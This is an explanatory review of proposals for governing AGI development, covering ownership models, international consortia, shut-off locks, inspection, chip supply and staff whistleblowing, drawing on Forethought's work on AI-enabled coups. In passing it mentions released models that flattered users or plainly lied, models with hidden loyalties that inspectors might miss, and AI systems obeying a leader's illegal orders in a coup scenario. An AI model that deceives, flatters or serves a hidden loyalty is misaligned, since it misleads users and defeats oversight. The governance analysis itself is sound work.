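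He thinks three projects would be safer than one because they would compete and have to sell their services at reasonable prices. Customers would then have more power and could demand proof that an AI had no secret loyalty, and the other projects could punish a project that behaved badly. He still worries that the three might collude. He also doubts the pre-training compromise, since it keeps a single point of control, and would want close oversight to keep the companies using the models on an equal footing. He would avoid letting one person inside any such institution decide who else holds power.

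In a later note on *AI centralization and the One Ring*, he wrote that he had meant it mainly to convey a mood missing from discussions of AI after Aschenbrenner's essays, and that he would now usually recommend more substantial research. Another commenter there claimed that OpenAI had behaved inconsistently with its charter and that other centres of power had not reined it in, and concluded that there was little point in asking whether they could do so in theory.

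### Bostrom's shareholders

If private companies build AGI, much depends on who owns them. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in the companies, while the companies' home government sets the rules. Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the dangers of AGI widely known, holds this view without great conviction. He says the model is "basically the status quo", or at least that the status quo is an imperfect version of it.

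He is neutral on whether there should be one company or several, so his model allows for a monopoly. With one company, the government could waive competition law, let the company buy its rivals and restrict their access to chips. With several, it would do none of this.

In either version, the government could still block unsafe products and insist on measures against spies, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreign investors to sell. Citizens could influence a company as voters, customers and employees, and also as shareholders. Foreign governments would have several other ways to influence it:

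- regulating its products within their own borders
- suing it in American courts for neglecting its public mission, if it is a public benefit corporation (a company whose charter includes such a mission)
- putting pressure on Washington through diplomacy, or through any treaty that protects the company
- seizing its data centres on their territory, as a last resort, if the United States broke its promises

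Bostrom also suggests a lock for the data centres inside the United States. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message, and the computers would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six countries could stop the computers by withholding their messages, but five could not. This lock would be harder to trigger than MacAskill's switch, which, read literally, would let one founder stop everything. But it works only if the US government cannot remove it from machines on American soil.

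Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a US national project would exclude nearly everyone from ownership. Bostrom compares national ownership with open shareholding using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person owns everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for a project that all Americans own equally and nobody else owns. On this measure, open shareholding is slightly more equal.

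Comparing rich and poor gives a different answer. The richest 1 per cent of people own almost half the world's wealth, and probably more of its shares. Under Bostrom's equal American project, the best-off 1 per cent would own only about 24 per cent of it. Shareholding spreads ownership better between countries than between rich and poor. Bostrom argues that taxes on the profits, and charities or pension funds that buy shares for people who cannot afford them, would spread the gains further.

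Owning shares does not always bring control. In Bostrom's example, ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten and Class C shares carry 1,000, and founders might receive some of the Class C shares. He says the numbers are only illustrative and that both votes and profits should ideally be widely spread. But if one share in every thousand were Class C and the rest were Class A, the Class C holders would have just over half the votes. Savers in 100 countries could then own nearly the whole company but be unable to dismiss its chief executive.

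Bostrom compares his model with the three historical ones as follows.

| Model | What he thinks open investment does better | What he concedes to the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Needs no massive public funding, includes foreigners, and lets both company and government block decisions | Nothing on his list |
| CERN | Is quicker to set up, relies on tested company law, and can keep secrets more easily | Fairer between countries, and perhaps more acceptable to great powers |
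| Intelsat | Gives private investors a reason to resist seizure, and suits the existing companies | More official dignity, and profits that the United States does not tax first |

As he points out, none of the four models would stop competing projects without further bans, so anyone who wants a monopoly must argue for it separately.

A government project might have an advantage in an emergency that the table leaves out. Bostrom accepts that regulators would be too slow if AI improved very quickly, and that officials might then have to join the company's board meetings or share control through a partnership. His model allows for such forms of soft nationalisation, but he thinks shareholders might need extra safeguards to reassure them that their interests were protected.

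### What critics said about open investment

Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, sorts the criticisms of Bostrom's model into three groups: that it will not work, that it will not do enough, and that it will have bad side effects.

Some critics think the model will not work because they doubt that governments would respect the companies' property. China limits foreign investment and controls its own firms closely, and even the United States may not be able to make a credible promise to respect that property. Bostrom answers that this makes the model less likely to happen but no less desirable, and that investors who buy American bonds evidently expect the country to keep its financial commitments.

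Bonds are a poor guide to whether investors will keep control, however. A bondholder wants repayment, whereas an investor who wants a say in AGI needs the company to remain free to act on shareholders' votes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's export order led Anthropic to switch off two models for 18 days, although shareholders kept all their shares. Kalash counts export controls among the ways nationalisation begins. The promises Bostrom wants would have to cover methods like this, which leave ownership unchanged, but he also wants the government to keep the power to stop dangerous products. Officials who wanted control for its own sake could use that power and claim that safety required it.

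Critics who think the model does too little point out that shareholders can't stop an AI from escaping control or a criminal from misusing it, and that the model offers no path to a pause. Bostrom replies that governments can supplement his model with rules against these dangers. He concedes that a pause would need a different proposal.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, objects that the model would financially reward the heads of AI companies and their early investors for having made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom answers that countries do not currently tax people for doing this and that it might be wrong to punish them afterwards for following the incentives they had. He prefers moral praise and blame, and would accept higher taxes but nothing near 100 per cent. A commenter on the forum copy of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for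 AGI* also disliked punishment after the fact, but would accept the model only on conditions that included regulatory intervention.

Another problem is that the model's main defence against seizure could weaken regulation. Bostrom wants politicians and business leaders to own shares so that they will oppose confiscation. Their shares would also lose value if a regulator delayed a risky product, so they would have reason to oppose that too. Schneier and Sanders expect AI companies to welcome government shareholders partly for this reason.

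### How far a few rivals restrain each other

Several developers already exist, so there is some evidence of how competition affects them. Competition works best at correcting faults that customers notice. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. But the commenter who proposed the urn had by then become more pessimistic, because companies had released models that plainly lied, and many people, including the commenter, had switched to them for their greater capability. A model that behaved well in daily use while hiding other aims would give customers even less reason to leave. One of the authors agreed that this was discouraging, but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

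That estimate reflects how differently the benefits and risks of competition grow as developers are added. A second developer gives customers an alternative and adds a group of experts who could expose problems at the first. A sixth adds much less of either benefit, but it brings another set of weights to guard and another company that may cut its safety testing to catch up.

Rival experts can query a competitor's commercial models, but they cannot examine the private weights or test a stronger model that the company uses only internally. So competition reveals little about the systems that would matter most in a coup. Inspectors with access to unreleased models could fill this gap, and having several projects would let them learn from more than one group of engineers.

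Competition also restrains companies better than it restrains governments. When Anthropic refused in 2026 to let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes, the department could turn to other suppliers. An irreplaceable company would have had more bargaining power, provided that it was independent of the state, but nobody could have replaced it if it misbehaved. A single government project could not have refused. With several suppliers, a company's scruples protect the public only if its competitors share them. Bostrom notes the same effect in ordinary markets, where a company that declines to make a harmful product may leave the profits to another.

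Agreement is also easier among a few developers. Four companies can coordinate on a safety standard, but they can agree on prices or on which politicians to support, too. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that a handful of private companies are already starting to decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier. He takes the dangers seriously and does not want everything published. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete, which would add a developer that does not depend on the same investors.

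The protection may also shrink as companies replace their staff with AI. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* points out that a firm becomes easier to seize as it becomes more automated, because it depends less on employees who could refuse to work. A regulator that forces its way into development could become the new centre of power. A president might therefore seize several companies with few human employees one after another, unless their data centres were in different countries or the courts acted before the first seizure.

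## The checks compared, and whether they would hold

The six main plans differ a good deal in how much they leave open. "Not stated" in this table means the people behind a plan did not answer the question.

| Proposal | Who owns the project | Who decides | Who can see inside | Who can stop a training run | Who may use the models | What rivals remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission (2024) | Not stated; the government pays and companies work under contract | Not stated; left to the executive branch | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Other companies, if they can still get chips |
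| Aschenbrenner | Probably a joint venture of companies and the US government | Federal officials, the most senior with Senate approval | Not stated | Not stated | The government for military uses; companies later for civilian ones | None at home; China abroad |
| MAGIC | Member states | Not stated | Not stated, beyond vetted staff | Overseers, whom nobody names | Members, once a system is safe | None, unless a country stays out or cheats |
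| CERN for AI (Centre for Future Generations) | European states and partners | A board of government representatives | Two expert boards and the EU's auditors | The board of government representatives | Everyone at first; later vetted companies and paying customers | The existing companies |
| Intelsat for AGI | Member states and investors; the US holds 52 per cent | The US on most matters; a two-thirds majority on major ones | Not stated | Leaders of the founding countries, by switch | Members; restricted access for countries in good standing | None in member states; perhaps China |
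| Bostrom | Shareholders worldwide | Directors and voting shareholders, under the home government's rules | The home government, if its rules require access | The home government; perhaps foreign holders of cryptographic keys | Customers | Other companies, unless the government permits a monopoly |

Four of the six plans do not specify who can see inside the project, the most common gap in the table. Two do not specify who decides, and two do not specify who could stop a training run. The lack of inspection weakens other checks. Under MacAskill's plan, for instance, the founding governments could shut down the data centres but would have no inspectors to tell them when to do it.

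### Why early rules might not last

The founders of a project write its rules while it is weak. It then needs money from legislatures, chips from several countries and researchers who could work elsewhere, and all of them can insist on conditions. If the project succeeds, it will need them less, just when the rules matter most.

Hadshar and Davidson make this objection most clearly in *Should there be just one western AGI project*. They argue that any checks written into a single project's charter would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so the people in charge could go back on them more easily. A monopoly that breaks such a rule faces consequences only if somebody notices, complains and wins.

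Competition depends on policy too, because a government can end it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a literal but, she acknowledges, controversial reading of the Defense Production Act would let a president control the distribution of scarce goods. The government could then monopolise chips and in effect ban frontier training outside its own project. But a president who tried this would have to act in public, against some of the richest companies, whereas a project could quietly stop sending reports to its overseers. So Hadshar and Davidson are right that a monopoly's rules are easier to drop than competition is to end.

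A foreign rival can also give a project an excuse to lower its safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Hastings-Woodhouse described it in 2025, let the company do so if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A national project would have no domestic competitor to point to, but if Congress had founded it to beat China, its managers would have the same excuse.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, is more hopeful about early rules. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but gives several reasons to build them anyway:

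- Removing some safeguards takes the agreement of more than one party, as with the terms of a contract.
- Many people who would never plan a coup might take an easy opportunity, and safeguards can keep such opportunities from arising.
- A leader will find it hard to justify dropping a safeguard that costs little.
- Until people know who will control advanced AI, even the powerful have reason to want limits on whoever does.

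The point about opportunity is convincing, because a check is worth having even if it does not prevent every abuse of power. The point about self-interest is weaker, because a president who expects to control the only project would probably expect to be the one the checks limit.

Forethought wants all the safeguards in place before AI systems can give much help with a coup. After that, a check will probably last only if the people responsible for it can discover a breach and still control something the project needs.

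### Votes

A country with enough votes to amend the rules can defeat any limit that depends on voting. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a treaty that could be changed with two-thirds of the votes. A supermajority would also agree on a responsible scaling policy, which sets the safeguards that must be ready before models become more capable, and could presumably loosen it under pressure.

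The treaty could make some limits much harder to change, for example by requiring every founder's consent. MacAskill prefers to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, and nobody yet knows which technical rules will turn out to be mistakes. But a ban on using the models against opposition parties is very unlikely to be a mistake. Negotiators could entrench a few limits like this and leave the technical rules open to revision.

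Votes also need a means of enforcement, because a country that hosts the data centres can ignore a result it dislikes unless the other members can cut off money or chips, or switch off the machines.

### Legislatures and courts

Legislatures control the government's money, but a successful AI project might earn enough not to need it. Forethought compares AI with oil, since governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes often become less accountable to their citizens. The same could happen to a government that earned huge sums from AI. American officials cannot draw money from the Treasury unless Congress approves it, but a consortium or company that kept its own earnings could buy chips and hire staff without that approval. A statute could require the project to send its profits to the Treasury, so that Congress would have to vote on spending them.

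An expiry date might help even more. Narrowing a president's powers takes a new law, which the president can veto. If the project's legal authority instead lapsed every two years, its supporters would have to win a vote each time to renew it, and a veto would not help them. Most of the Defense Production Act already lapses unless Congress renews it. The project's leaders could still get around an expiry date by persuading lawmakers that China would win if the authority lapsed, or by carrying on without it.

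Courts usually act after the harm is done, and a government can do a lot of harm lawfully. Forethought points out that governments often leave legal powers unused because they have too few staff. A president with unlimited AI officials could, for example, enforce every obscure tax and licensing rule against opponents and leave supporters alone. Judges might find each case sound on its own facts, and the victims would have to prove that the government chose its targets deliberately.

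Forethought suggests that courts step in earlier in at least one area, by vetoing unlawful orders to large groups of autonomous weapons. The courts would need judges on call and enough facts to decide quickly. The weapons would have to obey the judges rather than their commander.

### Inspectors

Project leaders can defeat inspectors by choosing friendly ones, dismissing the others, classifying their findings or limiting what they see. The auditors that AI companies promised in the White House accord of September 2026 have no legal protection against this.

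A project may have much better AI than its inspectors, who could then fail to find a model's hidden loyalty to one person. If several developers had systems of about equal strength, those systems could monitor one another in the most sensitive uses. Forethought counts the loss of this check among the drawbacks of a merger.

Inspection is harder to avoid if it starts automatically. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's safety framework required new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. She wants the thresholds for reporting a dangerous capability to be well below those for stopping work, to give overseers time to debate what to do. A statute could impose such triggers on a national project and require it to send the results to Congress as well as its own managers. Forethought would include legislators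 from every major party, so that a president's allies could not keep the findings to themselves.

Between inspections, a digital fingerprint could help to check that the project was still using the model inspectors had tested. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's weights, and it changes if any weight changes. Inspectors would record the code when they tested the model and leave copies with several institutions, any of which could later ask for a new code and compare the two. This would not reveal a second, secret model on other machines, so inspectors would also need records of who was using the project's computing power and for what.

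### Split weights and shut-off switches

MacAskill and Bostrom rely on technical locks, which fail against anyone who has a decrypted copy of the model and enough machines to run it.

Shut-off switches can also conflict with security. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres cut off from outside networks to keep out thieves, and she says this rules out remote shutdown. Even the president would have to send the order to a designated person inside the project. MacAskill wants nine governments to be able to shut down the same kind of facility. Sending their signals over a network would give spies a possible way in, and anyone who forged a signal could stop the project. Bostrom's lock, which keeps the computers running only while enough countries send signed messages, has the same problem. Each founding country could instead station officials with the authority to cut the power at the site,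 but the host government could arrest them.

Spreading the data centres over several countries makes the locks harder to defeat, since no host would control all the centres. Engineers could build the locks into the chips before delivery, and members could test them in regular drills. Without drills, members might not discover that somebody had disabled a lock until they needed it.

If a project has already used its models to design weapons or fill factories with robots, switching off the data centre will not stop those weapons or robots. Forethought therefore wants autonomous weapons to have their own off-switches, with fixed code that does not depend on how the AI behaves.

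### Chip supply

The countries that supply advanced chips, or the machines and materials to make them, could cut off a project that broke its promises, unless it had stockpiled chips or learned to make its own.

MacAskill's bargain might weaken the check further. One reason MacAskill gives for the United States to join is that its partners would promise it a certain number of chips and put the project first in the queue. They might even agree to sell the most advanced chips to no one else. By signing, the partners would give up much of the threat that won them a place. The consortium could then use the chip supply against other countries, because only members could buy frontier chips and a two-thirds majority could refuse to admit a country.

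The partners could keep some of their power by delivering chips and chipmaking machines in instalments and stopping if the United States broke the treaty. MacAskill also suggests that other democracies could buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in a joint project. The chips would help them in negotiations, and they could use them to start a rival project if the joint one failed.

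He thinks their threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little by accepting partners. But if it gives up little under the terms of the partnership, those terms also do little to restrain it.

### Staff who refuse or report

People inside a project learn about abuses first, and any one of them can make them public. Managers can defeat this check by punishing those who speak up or by dividing the work so that nobody knows enough to object.

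American law protects such people unevenly. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld workers' right to refuse a task if they reasonably feared death or serious injury. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a similar right in an AI project would let engineers refuse their own duties but not halt the project.

She also looked at the official dissent channels of several federal agencies. At some, managers only have to receive a complaint. At others, a panel has to try to resolve it, which she would also require in an AGI project. Some agencies have retaliated against people who used these channels, even though their own rules forbid it. The Office of Special Counsel calls it "untested" whether federal whistleblower law protects people who use the channels.

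Better laws would help, but the staff's power comes mainly from being needed. The Manhattan Project scientists' petitions achieved little, but Groves could not have built a bomb if they had all quit.

### If AI replaces the people a leader needs

Forethought argues that leaders might stop needing people. Even dictators today rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders or go on strike. AI systems that did all these jobs and obeyed one person would remove that restraint. It could happen gradually:

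1. An army, a government or an AI company replaces staff with AI for ordinary reasons, such as speed or fear of a rival.
2. The leader insists that the new systems follow their orders. A president can cite the constitutional role of commander-in-chief, and a chief executive can cite productivity.
3. Nobody settles clearly what the systems should do if an order conflicts with the law.
4. The leader gives an illegal order, and no human whose refusal would matter is left to refuse it.

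In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they prioritize his directives, with only minimal checks on whether these are legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but he goes ahead, the courts permit it, and nobody breaks the law at that point.

A leader could seize power without automating everything. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Access to the strongest AI could also narrow within a project. Today many employees can use a company's best internal models because they need them for research. Once AI does the research, only a few leaders might have full access.

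The argument depends on AI far more capable than today's, as Forethought says. It also assumes that institutions will adopt such AI before deciding whom it should obey. Armies are usually cautious about new weapons, though Forethought expects competition between countries to hurry them.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a project might accept a higher risk of concentrated power than of losing control of its AI, because losing control would be irreversible. But a coup might be irreversible too if the new ruler had a loyal AI workforce, because there would be no human supporters who could turn against them. If so, a project should fear a seizure of power about as much as losing control of its AI.

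### Forethought's safeguards

Forethought proposes, among other checks, that AI should refuse improper requests in roles where people are no longer there to do so. Developers would train their systems to follow the law, to refuse to help anyone get round security, and to alert independent people if somebody asked for help with a coup. Each human officer would command a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general would still need subordinates to cooperate. Alternatively, several senior people would have to approve each order to a large group. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that such weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising.

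These rules would protect people only while the leader could not rewrite them. Laws are often ambiguous in a crisis, and a leader with excellent AI advice could draft an order that looked lawful. Strict rules also make a system less useful, so managers would be tempted to relax them. Researchers often adjust models, and an adjustment could remove the refusals. Forethought therefore wants security measures that bind even the most senior executives. Different human teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review the code.

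For a single national project, Forethought adds that companies should share in running it and several organisations should sell access to its models. It also recommends that legislative committees and courts oversee the project, ideally along with allied countries. It wants formal rules against using the AI for the political gain of a person or party, and limits on how much any official can decide alone.

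Of the six plans in the table, the Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI comes closest to meeting these conditions. Several governments would share control, the EU's courts and auditors would have jurisdiction under the plan's preferred legal form, and companies could license its models. MacAskill's consortium would include several governments and ban AI that is loyal to one country or person, but it gives courts and legislatures no role. Aschenbrenner's plan includes companies and allies and relies on existing law for the rest, while the Commission asked only for contracts.

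Forethought sees particular promise in contracts between companies and governments because neither side can change the terms alone. But in 2026, the Pentagon shut Anthropic out of military work when the company refused to change its terms.

The Quebec Agreement, Forethought's example of sharing decisions between countries, is no more encouraging.

### Whom Americans would trust

Checks that depend on Congress ultimately depend on voters, and several surveys have asked Americans who should control advanced AI. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 through a national panel run by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor the most capable systems, 78 per cent rated it at least 6 out of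 10, including 48 per cent who rated it 10.

They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The choices, in random order, were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and none of the above. The most common answer was "none of the above", which the researchers treat as having no opinion. Of those who chose an institution, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. The US government and private firms had moderate support.

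Most people who chose partnerships still cared about the race with China. Of this group, 72 per cent gave at least 6 out of 10 on both the importance of American leadership in AI and their concern about Chinese leadership.

Sargent and colleagues also estimated how each opinion changed the odds of choosing an institution over "none of the above". Their results imply that each extra point respondents gave to the importance of monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23 per cent. Each extra point of concern about China raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14 per cent but had no clear effect on support for a multinational partnership.

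This is more favourable to MacAskill than to the Commission, but we can learn little from it about any particular treaty. The question included no details about which countries would join or how they would vote. Many people who like the idea of a multinational partnership might object if foreign leaders could shut down data centres in Texas.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a similar preference. The institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, surveyed another 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents ranked international scientific organisations first, and national government agencies a very close second, when asked who should determine the course of advanced AI.

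Public confidence seems to depend on the type of international body. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reports that 41 per cent of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in research organisations such as CERN to manage AI, but only 29 per cent had as much in NATO. The figure was 49 per cent for the US military and 30 for the civilian government, so "the government" is also too broad a category. The original report on that survey, the Center for the Governance of AI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), predicted that the public would gain more influence over AI policy.

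More recent polls covered disputes between the government and AI companies. The survey firm Verasight polled 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, while the Commerce Department's export order on two of Anthropic's models was in force. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 49 per cent said the government should generally have the final say on safety, 15 per cent preferred the companies, and 35 per cent were not sure. When the question had no middle option, 81 per cent supported letting the federal government block the release of a system that posed a risk.

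Four months earlier, most people polled had sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February, the day after Hegseth gave the company its deadline. It found that 53 per cent thought AI companies should be free to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29 per cent thought they must give the military full access. More people opposed using emergency laws to force a company to comply (45 per cent) than supported it (35 per cent).

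The two polls are compatible if people mainly want someone to be able to say no, whether that is an official refusing a dangerous release or a company refusing a dangerous use.

Verasight also tested support for Senator Sanders's bill to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. It named Sanders to one random half of the sample and mentioned only "a Senator" to the other. Support was 64 per cent with his name and 69 per cent without it, though with about 840 people in each group, part of that gap could be chance. Across the whole sample, 25 per cent were very concerned about falling behind China, and 46 per cent about AI that people could not control or shut down. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to win support for a national project mainly by warning about China.

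Opinions like these can change a great deal within a few years. According to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52 per cent of voters now think big technology companies are a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47 per cent think the opposite. In 2019 the figures were 35 and 58 per cent.
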